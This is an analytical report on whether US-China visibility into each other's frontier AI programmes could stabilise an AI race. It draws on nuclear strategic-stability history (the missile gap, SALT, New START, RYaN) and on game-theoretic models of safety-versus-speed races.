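# Can the United States and China Keep an AI Arms Race Stable by Seeing Each Other's Programmes?

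## What is strategic stability, and what would each side need to see?

The United States and China lead the development of frontier AI models, those at or near the highest general capability yet reached. Both governments regard AI as a source of wealth and military power, and each fears that the other could gain a lead it cannot answer. These fears concern familiar military uses, such as faster targeting and more damaging cyberattacks, as well as automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. If automated research works well, a lead of a few months could grow quickly, perhaps into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer prevent its holder from getting its way. Nobody has shown that such a lead is attainable, but a government that believes it is has a reason to hurry, and possibly a reason to launch a preventive attack, using force now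 to stop a rival from becoming too strong later.

Nuclear strategists spent decades on a roughly similar problem, and people who write about the AI rivalry have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

### Stability and equilibrium

Strategic stability is a condition in which neither rival gains by striking first in a crisis or by rushing to build more weapons in peacetime. The part that concerns crises is called crisis stability. Suppose a country keeps all its nuclear bombers at two airfields. An enemy could destroy them in one raid, so when war seems near, the country's leaders feel pressure to launch the bombers before they lose them. The enemy can work this out and feels pressure to raid sooner. This can start a war that neither side wants. If the country moves some of its weapons onto submarines that nobody can find, a raid can no longer disarm it, and both sides can wait.

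Arms-race stability, the peacetime part of strategic stability, concerns each side's incentive to build faster because its rival might be doing so. Missile defence shows how it can fail. In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese arms-control specialist explains that American interceptors alarm Chinese experts because even a small number could stop the few Chinese nuclear weapons that would survive an American first strike. This gives China a reason to build more missiles, and the larger arsenal then worries American experts.

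In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, the nuclear-policy scholar James Acton (2013) treats the two parts as one phenomenon that occurs at different speeds. A government that fears its forces are vulnerable to a first strike can respond by firing them within minutes, raising their alert level within hours, moving existing missiles within months or building new ones over years. Acton defines deterrence between two countries as stable when neither "has or perceives an incentive" to change its forces, or to use them, for fear that the other would use nuclear weapons first in a crisis.

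The word "perceives" matters a good deal for AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays on the race towards AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. In one of them, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe. Fear that a rival is about to be able to disarm a nuclear power with an AI-enabled strike could prompt an attack, even though such a strike may be technically impossible.

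Acton does not count a build-up as arms-race instability if it has some cause other than fear of a first strike. By analogy, a data centre that a company builds to serve paying customers is not a sign of instability, though a rival may be unable to tell from outside why it was built.

"Equilibrium" comes from game theory and means that neither side gains by changing course alone. An equilibrium can be grim, since two countries that both race flat out are in equilibrium if each would be worse off as the only one to slow down. Two countries that both hold back are also in equilibrium if neither expects to gain from a sprint. That depends on how much a sprint could win and how soon the other side would notice and respond. Restraint cannot last if a year of secret work would win everything and neither country could detect it. If the rival would notice within a month and could catch up, a sprint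 would gain little. This is the main reason to think that stability in AI might depend on what each side can see.

### The security dilemma

Measures that one state takes for its own safety can make other states feel less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and the classic treatment is a 1978 article by Robert Jervis. Kreps, drawing on Jervis, treats uncertainty as its central feature. A state that cannot tell defensive measures from offensive ones assumes the worst and expands its own forces. The other side interprets that expansion in the same way, and after enough rounds waiting can look more dangerous than striking. Kreps thinks AI makes the problem worse because progress lies in datasets, proprietary code and private clusters of chips, not in missiles that can be counted.

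Qi Haotian of Peking University describes much the same spiral in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026). He thinks "security dilemma" is too mild a name for it, because each country hopes to use the new technology to shift the balance in its own favour rather than merely preserve the status quo.

This disagreement matters because better information should calm the two governments if they would accept rough parity and are only unsure of each other, but it may confirm their suspicions if each wants an advantage. Qi still proposes crisis channels for AI accidents and, perhaps later, a limited exchange of testing practices, but he warns that a rational understanding of shared risks will not by itself stop the spiral.

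### How a frontier model is made, and who makes it

A frontier model begins as a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Its developer feeds it large amounts of text from the internet, and training software adjusts the values until the network predicts the text well. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, attempting harder and harder problems by trial and error. Miles Brundage, who describes both stages in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, stresses that computing power and data have contributed more to progress than hand-written knowledge. A large training run can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. People in the field call this processing power "compute" and measure it in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP).

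Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Copying the file is easy, so Brundage expects that states able to steal frontier models would be limited mainly by computing power. Some developers publish the weights of their models, called open-weight models, for anyone to download and test. Others keep the weights private and sell access. Either way, staff can use a new model inside the company before outsiders get it, so the best publicly available model is not necessarily the best one that exists. Brundage recalls that around 2023 companies sometimes held models back for many months, whereas by 2025 they typically gave outside testers days or weeks.

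Private companies do most of the AI development in both the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the American leaders, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among the Chinese ones. "The American programme" and "the Chinese programme" are each shorthand for several competing firms and a government that buys from, regulates and sometimes directs them.

American and Chinese AI companies have different ties to the state. American companies ordinarily work for the military under contract and can turn contracts down, although Washington can press them with export controls and emergency production powers. Chinese companies also compete for private customers, but China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and many large firms house Communist Party committees. These facts do not establish how closely Beijing steers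 a given laboratory from week to week. Kreps worries that because commercial developers follow their own timelines and incentives, a company's misstep could set off an escalation that neither government chose. For the same reason, a government may have an incomplete view of what its own side is doing.

### What there is to see, and how

Visibility is how accurately and how soon one state can learn about the other's AI programme. Speed belongs in the definition because an accurate picture is of little use if it arrives after the sprint is over. There are five different things to learn about:

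- inputs: the chips, electricity, data and skilled people that go into the programme
- capability: what the best models can do, including those that the developer has not released
- security: how well the developer guards its weights and research secrets against theft
- use: who runs the models and for what, and in particular whether armed forces or intelligence agencies do
- aims: what the country's leaders intend to do with a lead, and what they would do if they thought they were losing

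A government can learn about a rival's AI programme in four ways. Open publication, which includes research papers, company announcements and open-weight models, is easy to follow, but the publisher chooses what to show. Remote observation uses national technical means (a state's own satellites and signals interception) and needs nobody's permission, though satellites reveal more about buildings than about software. Espionage can in principle reach anything, including the rival's aims, but a government that reveals what it learned may expose its source, and a spy who is caught does damage of another kind. Agreed disclosure or inspection requires the rival's consent, which makes the evidence easier to discuss openly but gives the rival a say in where inspectors go.

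Seeing one part of an AI programme does not reveal the others. An analyst with a satellite photograph of a new data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia, with a substation beside it, can estimate the power supply and from that, roughly, how many chips the site could run. But the photograph would look much the same whether the chips were training a new model, serving customers of an old one or standing idle. Even if a spy confirmed that a training run was under way, the analyst would not know how good the model would be or whether an army would get it.

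Use may be the hardest of the five to establish by agreement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, note that the military and civilian applications of AI are often functionally identical, so an inspector trying to tell them apart would have to dig into both military and economic secrets. Kreps is more hopeful and would settle for a moderate level of transparency, in which governments and companies track each other through published evaluations, compute footprints and disclosures about models, without opening their code or training data. But she assumes this transparency for the sake of her argument and does not show that the two countries have it.

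### The same words in Washington and Beijing

American nuclear specialists use "strategic stability" narrowly. Acton reports three senses of the term distinguished by Edward Warner, an American negotiator on the New START nuclear treaty with Russia. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. The second is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest is peaceful and harmonious relations. Governments often leave the term undefined. Among those that use it regularly, Acton found that the United States was the most consistent and frequently used the narrowest sense.

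Chinese experts fall into two schools, according to a specialist who wrote for Brookings. Men Honghua of Tongji University represents the holistic school. He and his collaborators define strategic stability as comprehensive stability among nations, with nuclear weapons as one factor among many. The reductionist school uses the term much as American specialists do, to mean low incentives to launch nuclear attacks and to engage in an arms race. The Brookings specialist and the military scholar Lu Yin both belong to the reductionist school, but the specialist admits that the holistic school has more influence among international relations scholars and foreign policy practitioners. That influence may explain why the agendas of nuclear dialogues with Chinese experts often include quite general topics.

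The reductionists accept the American definition of strategic stability but object to American conduct. They think the United States contradicts itself by seeking to discuss strategic stability while building defences that could cancel China's ability to retaliate. The specialist argues that stability between unequal arsenals is possible if Washington accepts China's ability to retaliate and stops trying to remove it. Washington has reached no consensus on this, partly because some Americans expect that China would use its conventional forces more boldly if it were secure against nuclear attack.

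Official Chinese language in 2026 is much closer to the holistic school. When Xi Jinping received Donald Trump in Beijing on 14 May, he proposed a relationship of "constructive strategic stability". *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the phrase four elements: cooperation as the mainstay, competition within proper limits, manageable differences and a peace that both can expect. It does not mention nuclear weapons. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), adopted nearly the same phrase and added the condition "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity".

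In *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu writes that the term often implies reducing risk between rivals when Washington uses it. For Beijing, she writes, it also means that the United States should respect China's "core interests", Taiwan above all, and stop defining the relationship mainly as strategic competition. The American fact sheet left Taiwan out. In *Strategic stability needs a shared meaning*, published in the state-run magazine *Beijing Review*, the Chinese commentators Wang and Long (2026) fear that the American wording, "fairness and reciprocity", would turn a long-term framework into a series of trade bargains in which Washington sets the standard and China adjusts.

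*Why US and China are struggling to reach a consensus* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Sun Yun of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told a forum in Beijing in July that the two sides had no shared understanding of what "strategic stability" means. At the same forum, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University warned that renewed American arms sales to Taiwan would mean no strategic stability at all. That warning is nearly true by definition if the term is understood broadly, but it is odd on the narrow definition, because such sales do not in themselves give either country a reason to use nuclear weapons first.

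The difference affects how officials approach AI. An American official who proposes to exchange data on training runs can treat this as a technical matter, separate from the rest of the rivalry. Clifford Kupchan of the Eurasia Group, a risk consultancy, urged the same forum to keep the most important issues separate in this way, as Washington and Moscow once did with arms control. For a Chinese official who holds the broad view, AI is one part of a relationship that also includes Taiwan and trade, and trouble in any part can harm the others. Xinhua's *Turning vision into action for China-U.S. constructive strategic stability* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency, applies the formula to AI by calling for the two countries to draw on their strengths "rather than guard against each other".

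China's nuclear history also gives its strategists a reason to be wary of visibility itself. In the 1980s its long-range arsenal was so small that it could hardly have survived a first strike. Beijing kept the number of weapons secret, so an attacker could not be confident of destroying them all. The specialist writing for Brookings calls this "quantitative ambiguity" and says that China had to rely on it until American detection improved and China had to depend partly on mobile missiles and submarines instead. By that reasoning, the weaker side's secrecy helped keep the peace, and a clearer American view of the arsenal would have put that peace at risk.

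## How did visibility support nuclear stability, and where did it fail?

China kept its nuclear arsenal secret in the 1980s because it was a small and weak nuclear power. The United States and the Soviet Union left a much longer record, in which better information eased their rivalry in some years and intensified it in others. Writers on AI rely heavily on that record. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI governance from nuclear history, and found that they use that history partly as a warning about what would not work.

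### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country had organised mass production of such missiles. American analysts had little evidence to check this against. The United States had almost no spies in the Soviet military, foreigners could not visit most of the Soviet Union, and the U-2 spy plane had photographed only part of it. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a collection published by the CIA, records that the agency's analysts accepted the claim of mass production as fact.

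In February 1960 the American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 and 350 to 450 by mid-1963. Their forecast, then secret, is now public in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. The analysts based much of it on reasoning about Soviet motives. They calculated that 400 to 500 missiles in mid-1961 would let Moscow cripple the bases of Strategic Air Command, the American bomber force. They judged that Soviet leaders would not pay for a crash programme of that size, and settled on a lower range that seemed enough for deterrence. The Air Force's intelligence chief, who thought Moscow wanted decisive superiority, forecast 640 by mid-1963.

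Six months later the agencies reviewed the evidence again in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. They reported that they could not positively identify a single operational launch site, or any troops training to use the missiles, but they still projected hundreds of launchers. For mid-1963 the director of central intelligence favoured a projection of 400, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200. The Army's representative objected in a footnote that much of the evidence was negative, and that rejecting it as insufficient led to overestimates.

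The Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, and it had the most to gain from them. A large Soviet force would justify more of the American bombers and missiles that it operated, and it was competing with the Army and Navy for money. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes Strategic Air Command officers who insisted that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries. To show that there was no large force, American intelligence had to look nearly everywhere one could be, because photographs of a few empty sites could not refute such claims.

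Meanwhile the gap had become an election issue. John F. Kennedy used it in his 1958 Senate campaign and again when he ran for president, as speakers at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* recalled. President Eisenhower had better information than his critics, but he could not use it to settle the argument because much of it came from U-2 flights that he kept secret even from Congress.

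The evidence that settled it came mainly from satellites. Corona, a CIA satellite, photographed Soviet territory and dropped its film in a capsule that an aircraft caught in mid-air. According to *CORONA*, a history by the NRO, the American agency that runs spy satellites, twelve missions failed before the first full success on 18 August 1960. It covered 1.65 million square miles and brought back more film than the whole U-2 programme had until then. The early pictures had a ground resolution of only about 40 feet, but that was enough to look for missile complexes beside railway lines.

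Even so, the official numbers took more than a year to fall. In a memorandum of 6 September 1961, published by the State Department, the agencies' estimates of how many launchers the Soviets had had that summer still ranged from "a few" to 125. Later that month, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, they revised the forecast sharply and put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50.

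| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | about 50–200, depending on the agency | 200, 400 or 700, depending on the agency | 700 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 | about 250 |

The new forecast proved fairly accurate. A later estimate published by the State Department put the number of operational launchers at 105 to 120 on 1 October 1963. The revised figure for 1961 was, if anything, still too high, since Bird and Bird report that the Soviets deployed their unwieldy first ICBM at only one operational location. Bird and Bird also give some of the credit to a spy, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, who reported in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing.

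The correction removed the fear, based on the CIA's 1960 figures, that the Soviets might be able to destroy most American bomber bases by late 1961. By September 1961 the agencies thought the existing Soviet missiles posed only a limited threat to nuclear forces based in the United States. They wrote that Moscow could probably add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from 1963, but that it would first have to start a major programme of site construction, which they expected to detect.

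Visibility did not end the American build-up. The Kennedy administration sped up production of Polaris missile submarines and expanded the Minuteman ICBM programme, which eventually put 1,000 missiles in silos, even though it knew the United States was ahead. Visibility had removed the main public argument for hurrying, but by then the programmes had other supporters.

### Saying it out loud

On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told a meeting of businessmen in Virginia what the administration had learned about the balance of forces. He said the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles, and could strike back after a surprise attack at least as hard as the Soviets could strike first. *Time* printed long excerpts. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public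 Broadcasting, 1986), he told WGBH that the administration had concluded by February or March 1961 that the gap was in America's favour. He linked the speech to Soviet pressure on West Berlin and to discussions with NATO allies.

Khrushchev already knew how few ICBMs he had. He learned from the speech that the Americans knew too, and would say so in public. He had used bluff as a substitute for missiles, and he now needed another. According to the September 1961 estimate, the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. From Cuba, those missiles could hit some of the American targets that otherwise required ICBMs. Khrushchev decided to send them there in the spring of 1962.

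Gilpatric's speech probably made Soviet inferiority more humiliating and more urgent to fix, but the evidence does not show that Khrushchev would have kept the missiles out of Cuba without it. A reviewer for The American Scholar reports that the historian Serhii Plokhy gives Khrushchev two motives, redressing the nuclear imbalance and protecting Fidel Castro from an American invasion. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* emphasises strategic inferiority, for which Cuba offered a "quick solution". Neither motive depended on the speech, because the imbalance was real and growing whatever anyone said about it, and the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961 had given Castro good reason to expect another attempt.

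Ignorance also contributed to the crisis. According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, Americans' mistaken belief in a missile gap helped lead to the deployment of American missiles in Europe. The missiles in Turkey became a Soviet grievance, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove them as part of the settlement.

### From trespass to treaty right

In the 1950s the United States had to violate Soviet airspace to see inside the Soviet Union. Soviet protests were one reason Eisenhower stopped U-2 flights for sixteen months at the height of the missile gap controversy. The Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, and the resulting dispute wrecked a summit in Paris two weeks later. Reconnaissance satellites carried no pilot and flew above national airspace. Moscow objected to them at first, but it launched its own in 1962 and dropped its demand for a ban the following year.

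On 26 May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements that gave this practice a legal basis. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile-defence sites with no more than 100 interceptors each, so that neither could hope to block the other's retaliation. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced it, froze the number of ICBM and submarine missile launchers for five years. Both agreements had essentially the same rules on observation. Each country would check compliance by national technical means, and neither would interfere with the other's means or deliberately conceal anything to impede them. A joint commission would deal with doubts about compliance.

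The negotiators limited launchers largely because satellites could count them. A silo takes many months to build and cannot be moved, and a submarine's missile tubes are visible during construction. But satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried. Both countries were fitting several warheads to each missile, and the total kept rising throughout the 1970s while launchers stayed within the agreed limits.

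The system could also catch a violation. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help to guide interceptors. The Soviet government insisted for years that the radar was for tracking satellites, then admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty, and dismantled it. The admission took six years, but one radar could not have changed the nuclear balance in that time.

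Later treaties used on-site inspections to check what satellites could not see. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let inspectors watch the destruction of missiles and keep watch outside a missile factory in each country. START I, signed in 1991, added regular exchanges of data and many more inspections. New START was signed on 8 April 2010 and took effect on 5 February 2011, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers.

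SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* reports that the treaty allowed 18 on-site inspections and two exchanges of data a year. Ten of the inspections were for bases with deployed weapons. The inspected side declared how many warheads each missile at a base carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts removed its nose cone and covered the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without learning their design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections under the treaty and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons.

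Most of this stopped well before the treaty expired. The two sides suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and Washington withheld its data in response. *The Aftermath*, a report by the Federation of American Scientists, quotes an American assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number during portions of 2024". Inspections at the bases might have allowed the Americans to establish whether it had.

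New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Russia had offered to keep to its numerical limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but FAS found no sign that he replied before the deadline. On the day of expiry he called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations mentioned reports that the United States and Russia had agreed to keep talking about a successor, while the Arms Control Association reported no active negotiations. RFE/RL reported that no binding limits, inspections or verification remained. New START also contained the last version of the 1972 rules on satellites and concealment, so those lapsed with it. The satellites still operate, and a separate 1988 agreement still commits both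 countries to announce launches of long-range missiles in advance.

China never joined any of these treaties, and the Trump administration says that future arms control is impossible without China. Chinese specialists have their own grievance about openness, according to the arms-control expert writing for Brookings. In the early 1990s China showed American nuclear scientists around its weapons laboratory and test site. The Americans had indicated that they would host a return visit at their Nevada test site, but then refused. Exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories began in the mid-1990s and collapsed after a congressional inquiry's 1999 Cox Report accused China of stealing warhead designs. The expert says Chinese organisers still worry that Washington will obstruct any reciprocal arrangement.

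### Counting lit windows

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his senior officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. He ordered a worldwide search for warning signs, called RYaN after the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Moscow asked its officers in Western capitals to note how many windows were lit at night in defence ministries, how many cars stood outside, and whether governments were stocking up on blood. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and the reports alarmed Moscow further.

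The KGB also ran a computer model that compared Soviet strength with American strength, using tens of thousands of weighted data points. The United States always scored 100. According to a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, Soviet officials thought that a Soviet score of 60 was safe and anything below 40 was dangerous. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45.

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Tensions were already high because the Soviets had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and new American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes were about to arrive in West Germany. During the exercise, the Soviets put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

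Historians still argue about how close this came to war. The 1990 review, declassified in 2015, concluded that the Soviet fear may have been genuine and that the United States might unwittingly have put relations on a hair trigger. American intelligence had judged in May 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict and that much of the alarm was propaganda. The historian Simon Miles similarly argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), using records from the former Warsaw Pact states, that RYaN was still half built in 1983 and that the top leadership did not expect an attack. The military alerts are reasonably well documented, but nobody has produced a record of Soviet leaders discussing a pre-emptive strike that week, so the stronger claims of a near-war are inferred from what the forces did.

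On either reading, RYaN was a poor way to detect preparations for an attack. Lights stay on in a defence ministry when staff are preparing a budget as well as when they are planning a war, and adding up thousands of such signs does not make them more informative. Better information about RYaN itself did some good. London, and through it Washington, learned from Gordievsky's reports that the Soviets might really be frightened, and Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that November that someone should tell them nobody intended to attack.

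### A programme that satellites could not count

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, a few weeks before the ABM Treaty was signed. It bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of violating it can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme.

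American satellites photographed many of the buildings in the Soviet biological weapons programme, but the pictures proved little because a plant that grows anthrax bacteria in steel tanks looks much like one that makes vaccines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Fifteen years later, in 1994, an American and Russian team showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

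Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, revealed the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme. When British and American experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991, their hosts could still offer a peaceful explanation for most of the equipment. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind when he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no weapons programme. Neither side could see into the other's laboratories, so a false belief about the Americans had helped keep the Soviet programme going for almost two decades.

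### When a count becomes a target list

The pictures that ended fears of a missile gap also showed where the Soviet missiles were. In September 1961 the Soviet Union had perhaps two dozen launchers, and American analysts described the sites as "soft", meaning that nothing protected them from a nearby explosion. This reassured Washington, but Moscow now faced an enemy that had a large bomber force and knew where to find its small, vulnerable deterrent.

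Some Americans did consider using the advantage. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a National Security Council meeting on 20 July 1961 and interpreted it as showing that military and intelligence chiefs presented Kennedy with plans for a surprise attack. Some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently expected a period of missile superiority in late 1963, perhaps great enough for a successful first strike. The record is short and second-hand, so this interpretation should be treated with caution. A memorandum from September 1961 is better evidence. In it, Carl Kaysen of the White House staff discussed how a small surprise attack might destroy Soviet long-range forces if the Berlin crisis led to war. Kennedy adopted no such plan, but American planners could devise one partly because they now knew how few targets there were.

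The Soviet Union responded by making its missiles harder to destroy. By October 1963 about 20 of its operational launchers were in hardened silos, according to the estimate published by the State Department, and submarines and mobile missiles came later. To make mobile launchers countable, START I let each side ask the other, several times a year, to display them at their bases for satellites to see. The launchers could then drive back into the forest, so the count did not help the other side target them.

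China has no such arrangement with the United States. The specialist writing for Brookings says that after China turned to submarines and mobile missiles, the United States improved its ability to detect Chinese submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific, and began trying to track mobile missiles from space. To a Chinese planner, this surveillance threatens China's ability to retaliate, much as American interceptors do, even if an American analyst might describe it as intelligence-gathering.

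### Five conditions

Visibility helped the two superpowers when five conditions held, at least roughly. They are inferences from a single rivalry, and they overlap.

The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to SALT I because satellites could count the important objects, which were missile silos and submarine launch tubes. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile's nose cone, and the agreement did not limit them. Nor could satellites show whether a fermentation tank was being used to make biological weapons.

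The objects also changed slowly compared with the speed of observation. In September 1961, American analysts estimated that even in the fastest build-up they considered, the Soviets would need about 18 months to bring a new ICBM site into service, so a satellite that missed the site in one season could find it in the next. The margin was much smaller in Cuba. Washington had kept its U-2s away from the western end of the island for more than a month, for fear of losing one. It found the missiles on 14 October 1962, about five weeks after the first of them had arrived, when some were nearly ready to fire.

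Secure retaliatory forces made mistakes survivable, and this condition may have mattered most. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter reviewed American forecasts from the 1960s and showed that most had underestimated the Soviet buildup, which reached roughly 1,500 ICBMs by 1972. This was a far more dangerous kind of error than the missile gap, when Americans had overestimated the Soviet force. Yet it caused much less panic at the time, probably because American missiles in silos and submarines could have retaliated in any case. The supposed missile gap was frightening in 1960 because American bombers sat on exposed airfields.

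Each side could monitor the other's nuclear weapons without learning how to build them. A photograph of a silo does not show how to build a missile, and New START's inspectors counted warheads that were kept under covers. By contrast, the Soviet spies at Los Alamos during the Second World War sent home bomb designs along with the news that a bomb was coming. Monitoring also could not be allowed to give either side the means to destroy the other's weapons, which is why mobile launchers could drive away after they were counted.

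Finally, each side came to tolerate being observed, and after 1972 treaty law protected the observation. Before that, each U-2 flight risked causing the kind of dispute it might have helped to prevent. Toleration was easier once the United States and the Soviet Union both had satellites, because each had more to lose if neither could observe the other than it did from being observed.

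## Does knowing more about a rival make a race safer?

The Cold War is a single case, and nobody can rerun it without satellites to see what difference they made. Game theorists can instead model two rivals' goals and abilities, then change only what each rival knows and work out how the race goes. The numbers in these models are invented, so the models are not forecasts, but they help show which assumptions a conclusion depends on. Their conclusions vary a good deal, and in some models better information makes the race more dangerous.

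### A race in which safety costs speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote an early and influential model of this kind, *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability, a number that represents its talent and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is its capability minus s. The team with the best performance wins and switches on its AI, which works safely with probability s. Otherwise, a disaster ruins everyone.

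A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and runs from 0 to 1. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster, and when e is close to 0, it hardly minds which team wins safely.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let Δ be the leader's lead. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. To overtake, the laggard must make up the whole lead by cutting precautions, which leaves it with a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning on those terms is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s. So it will overtake if

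s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader wants its safety level, s, to be as high as possible, because s is also its chance of surviving to benefit from winning. But any level above Δ/e tempts the laggard to overtake, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25 and runs a 75 per cent risk of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.5 and the risk is 50 per cent. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive the same result as a special case of their own model. They also show that the laggard's safety level is (1 − e) times the leader's, where e is the enmity. When the enmity is 0.5, the laggard's safety level is 0.25, which is just low enough for its performance to match the leader's. The leader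 still wins because the model breaks ties in its favour, but it would lose if it chose a higher safety level.

Armstrong and his colleagues compared races in which teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which all capabilities are public. The table applies the model's rules to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some maximum.

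| Enmity | Maximum capability | Risk if capabilities are unknown | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Their main conclusion was that information increases the danger, and the first three rows broadly support it. Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether cutting precautions will gain it anything. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks when they are weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, any two closely matched teams will cut precautions, however strong they both are. The last row is an exception because, with less enmity and a narrow range of capabilities, making capabilities public is safer than having each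 team know only its own.

A government could not choose complete ignorance. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a lower bound, since a real state understands at least something about its own programme. The practical comparison is therefore between the last two columns.

### What luck does to the result

Armstrong's model has no luck in it, and the better performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of the set-up but let the weaker performer win sometimes. In their version, the better performer wins with probability

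1 / (1 + exp(−m × performance lead))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the "decisiveness" of the race, meaning how reliably better performance brings victory. With a performance lead of 0.25, the better performer wins 56 per cent of the time if m is 1, 82 per cent if m is 6, and 99 per cent if m is 20. Decisiveness in this sense has nothing to do with the size of the prize, so it should not be confused with a decisive strategic advantage. Enmity is the part of the model that measures how much it hurts to lose.

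Disclosure now has two opposing effects. If rivals discover that they are far apart, they compete less and the leader can take more precautions, but if they discover that they are close, both cut precautions to get ahead. The harmful effect outweighs the other only when the race is highly decisive. In the paper's main numerical example, where enmity is 0.9, public information is riskier than private information when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6.

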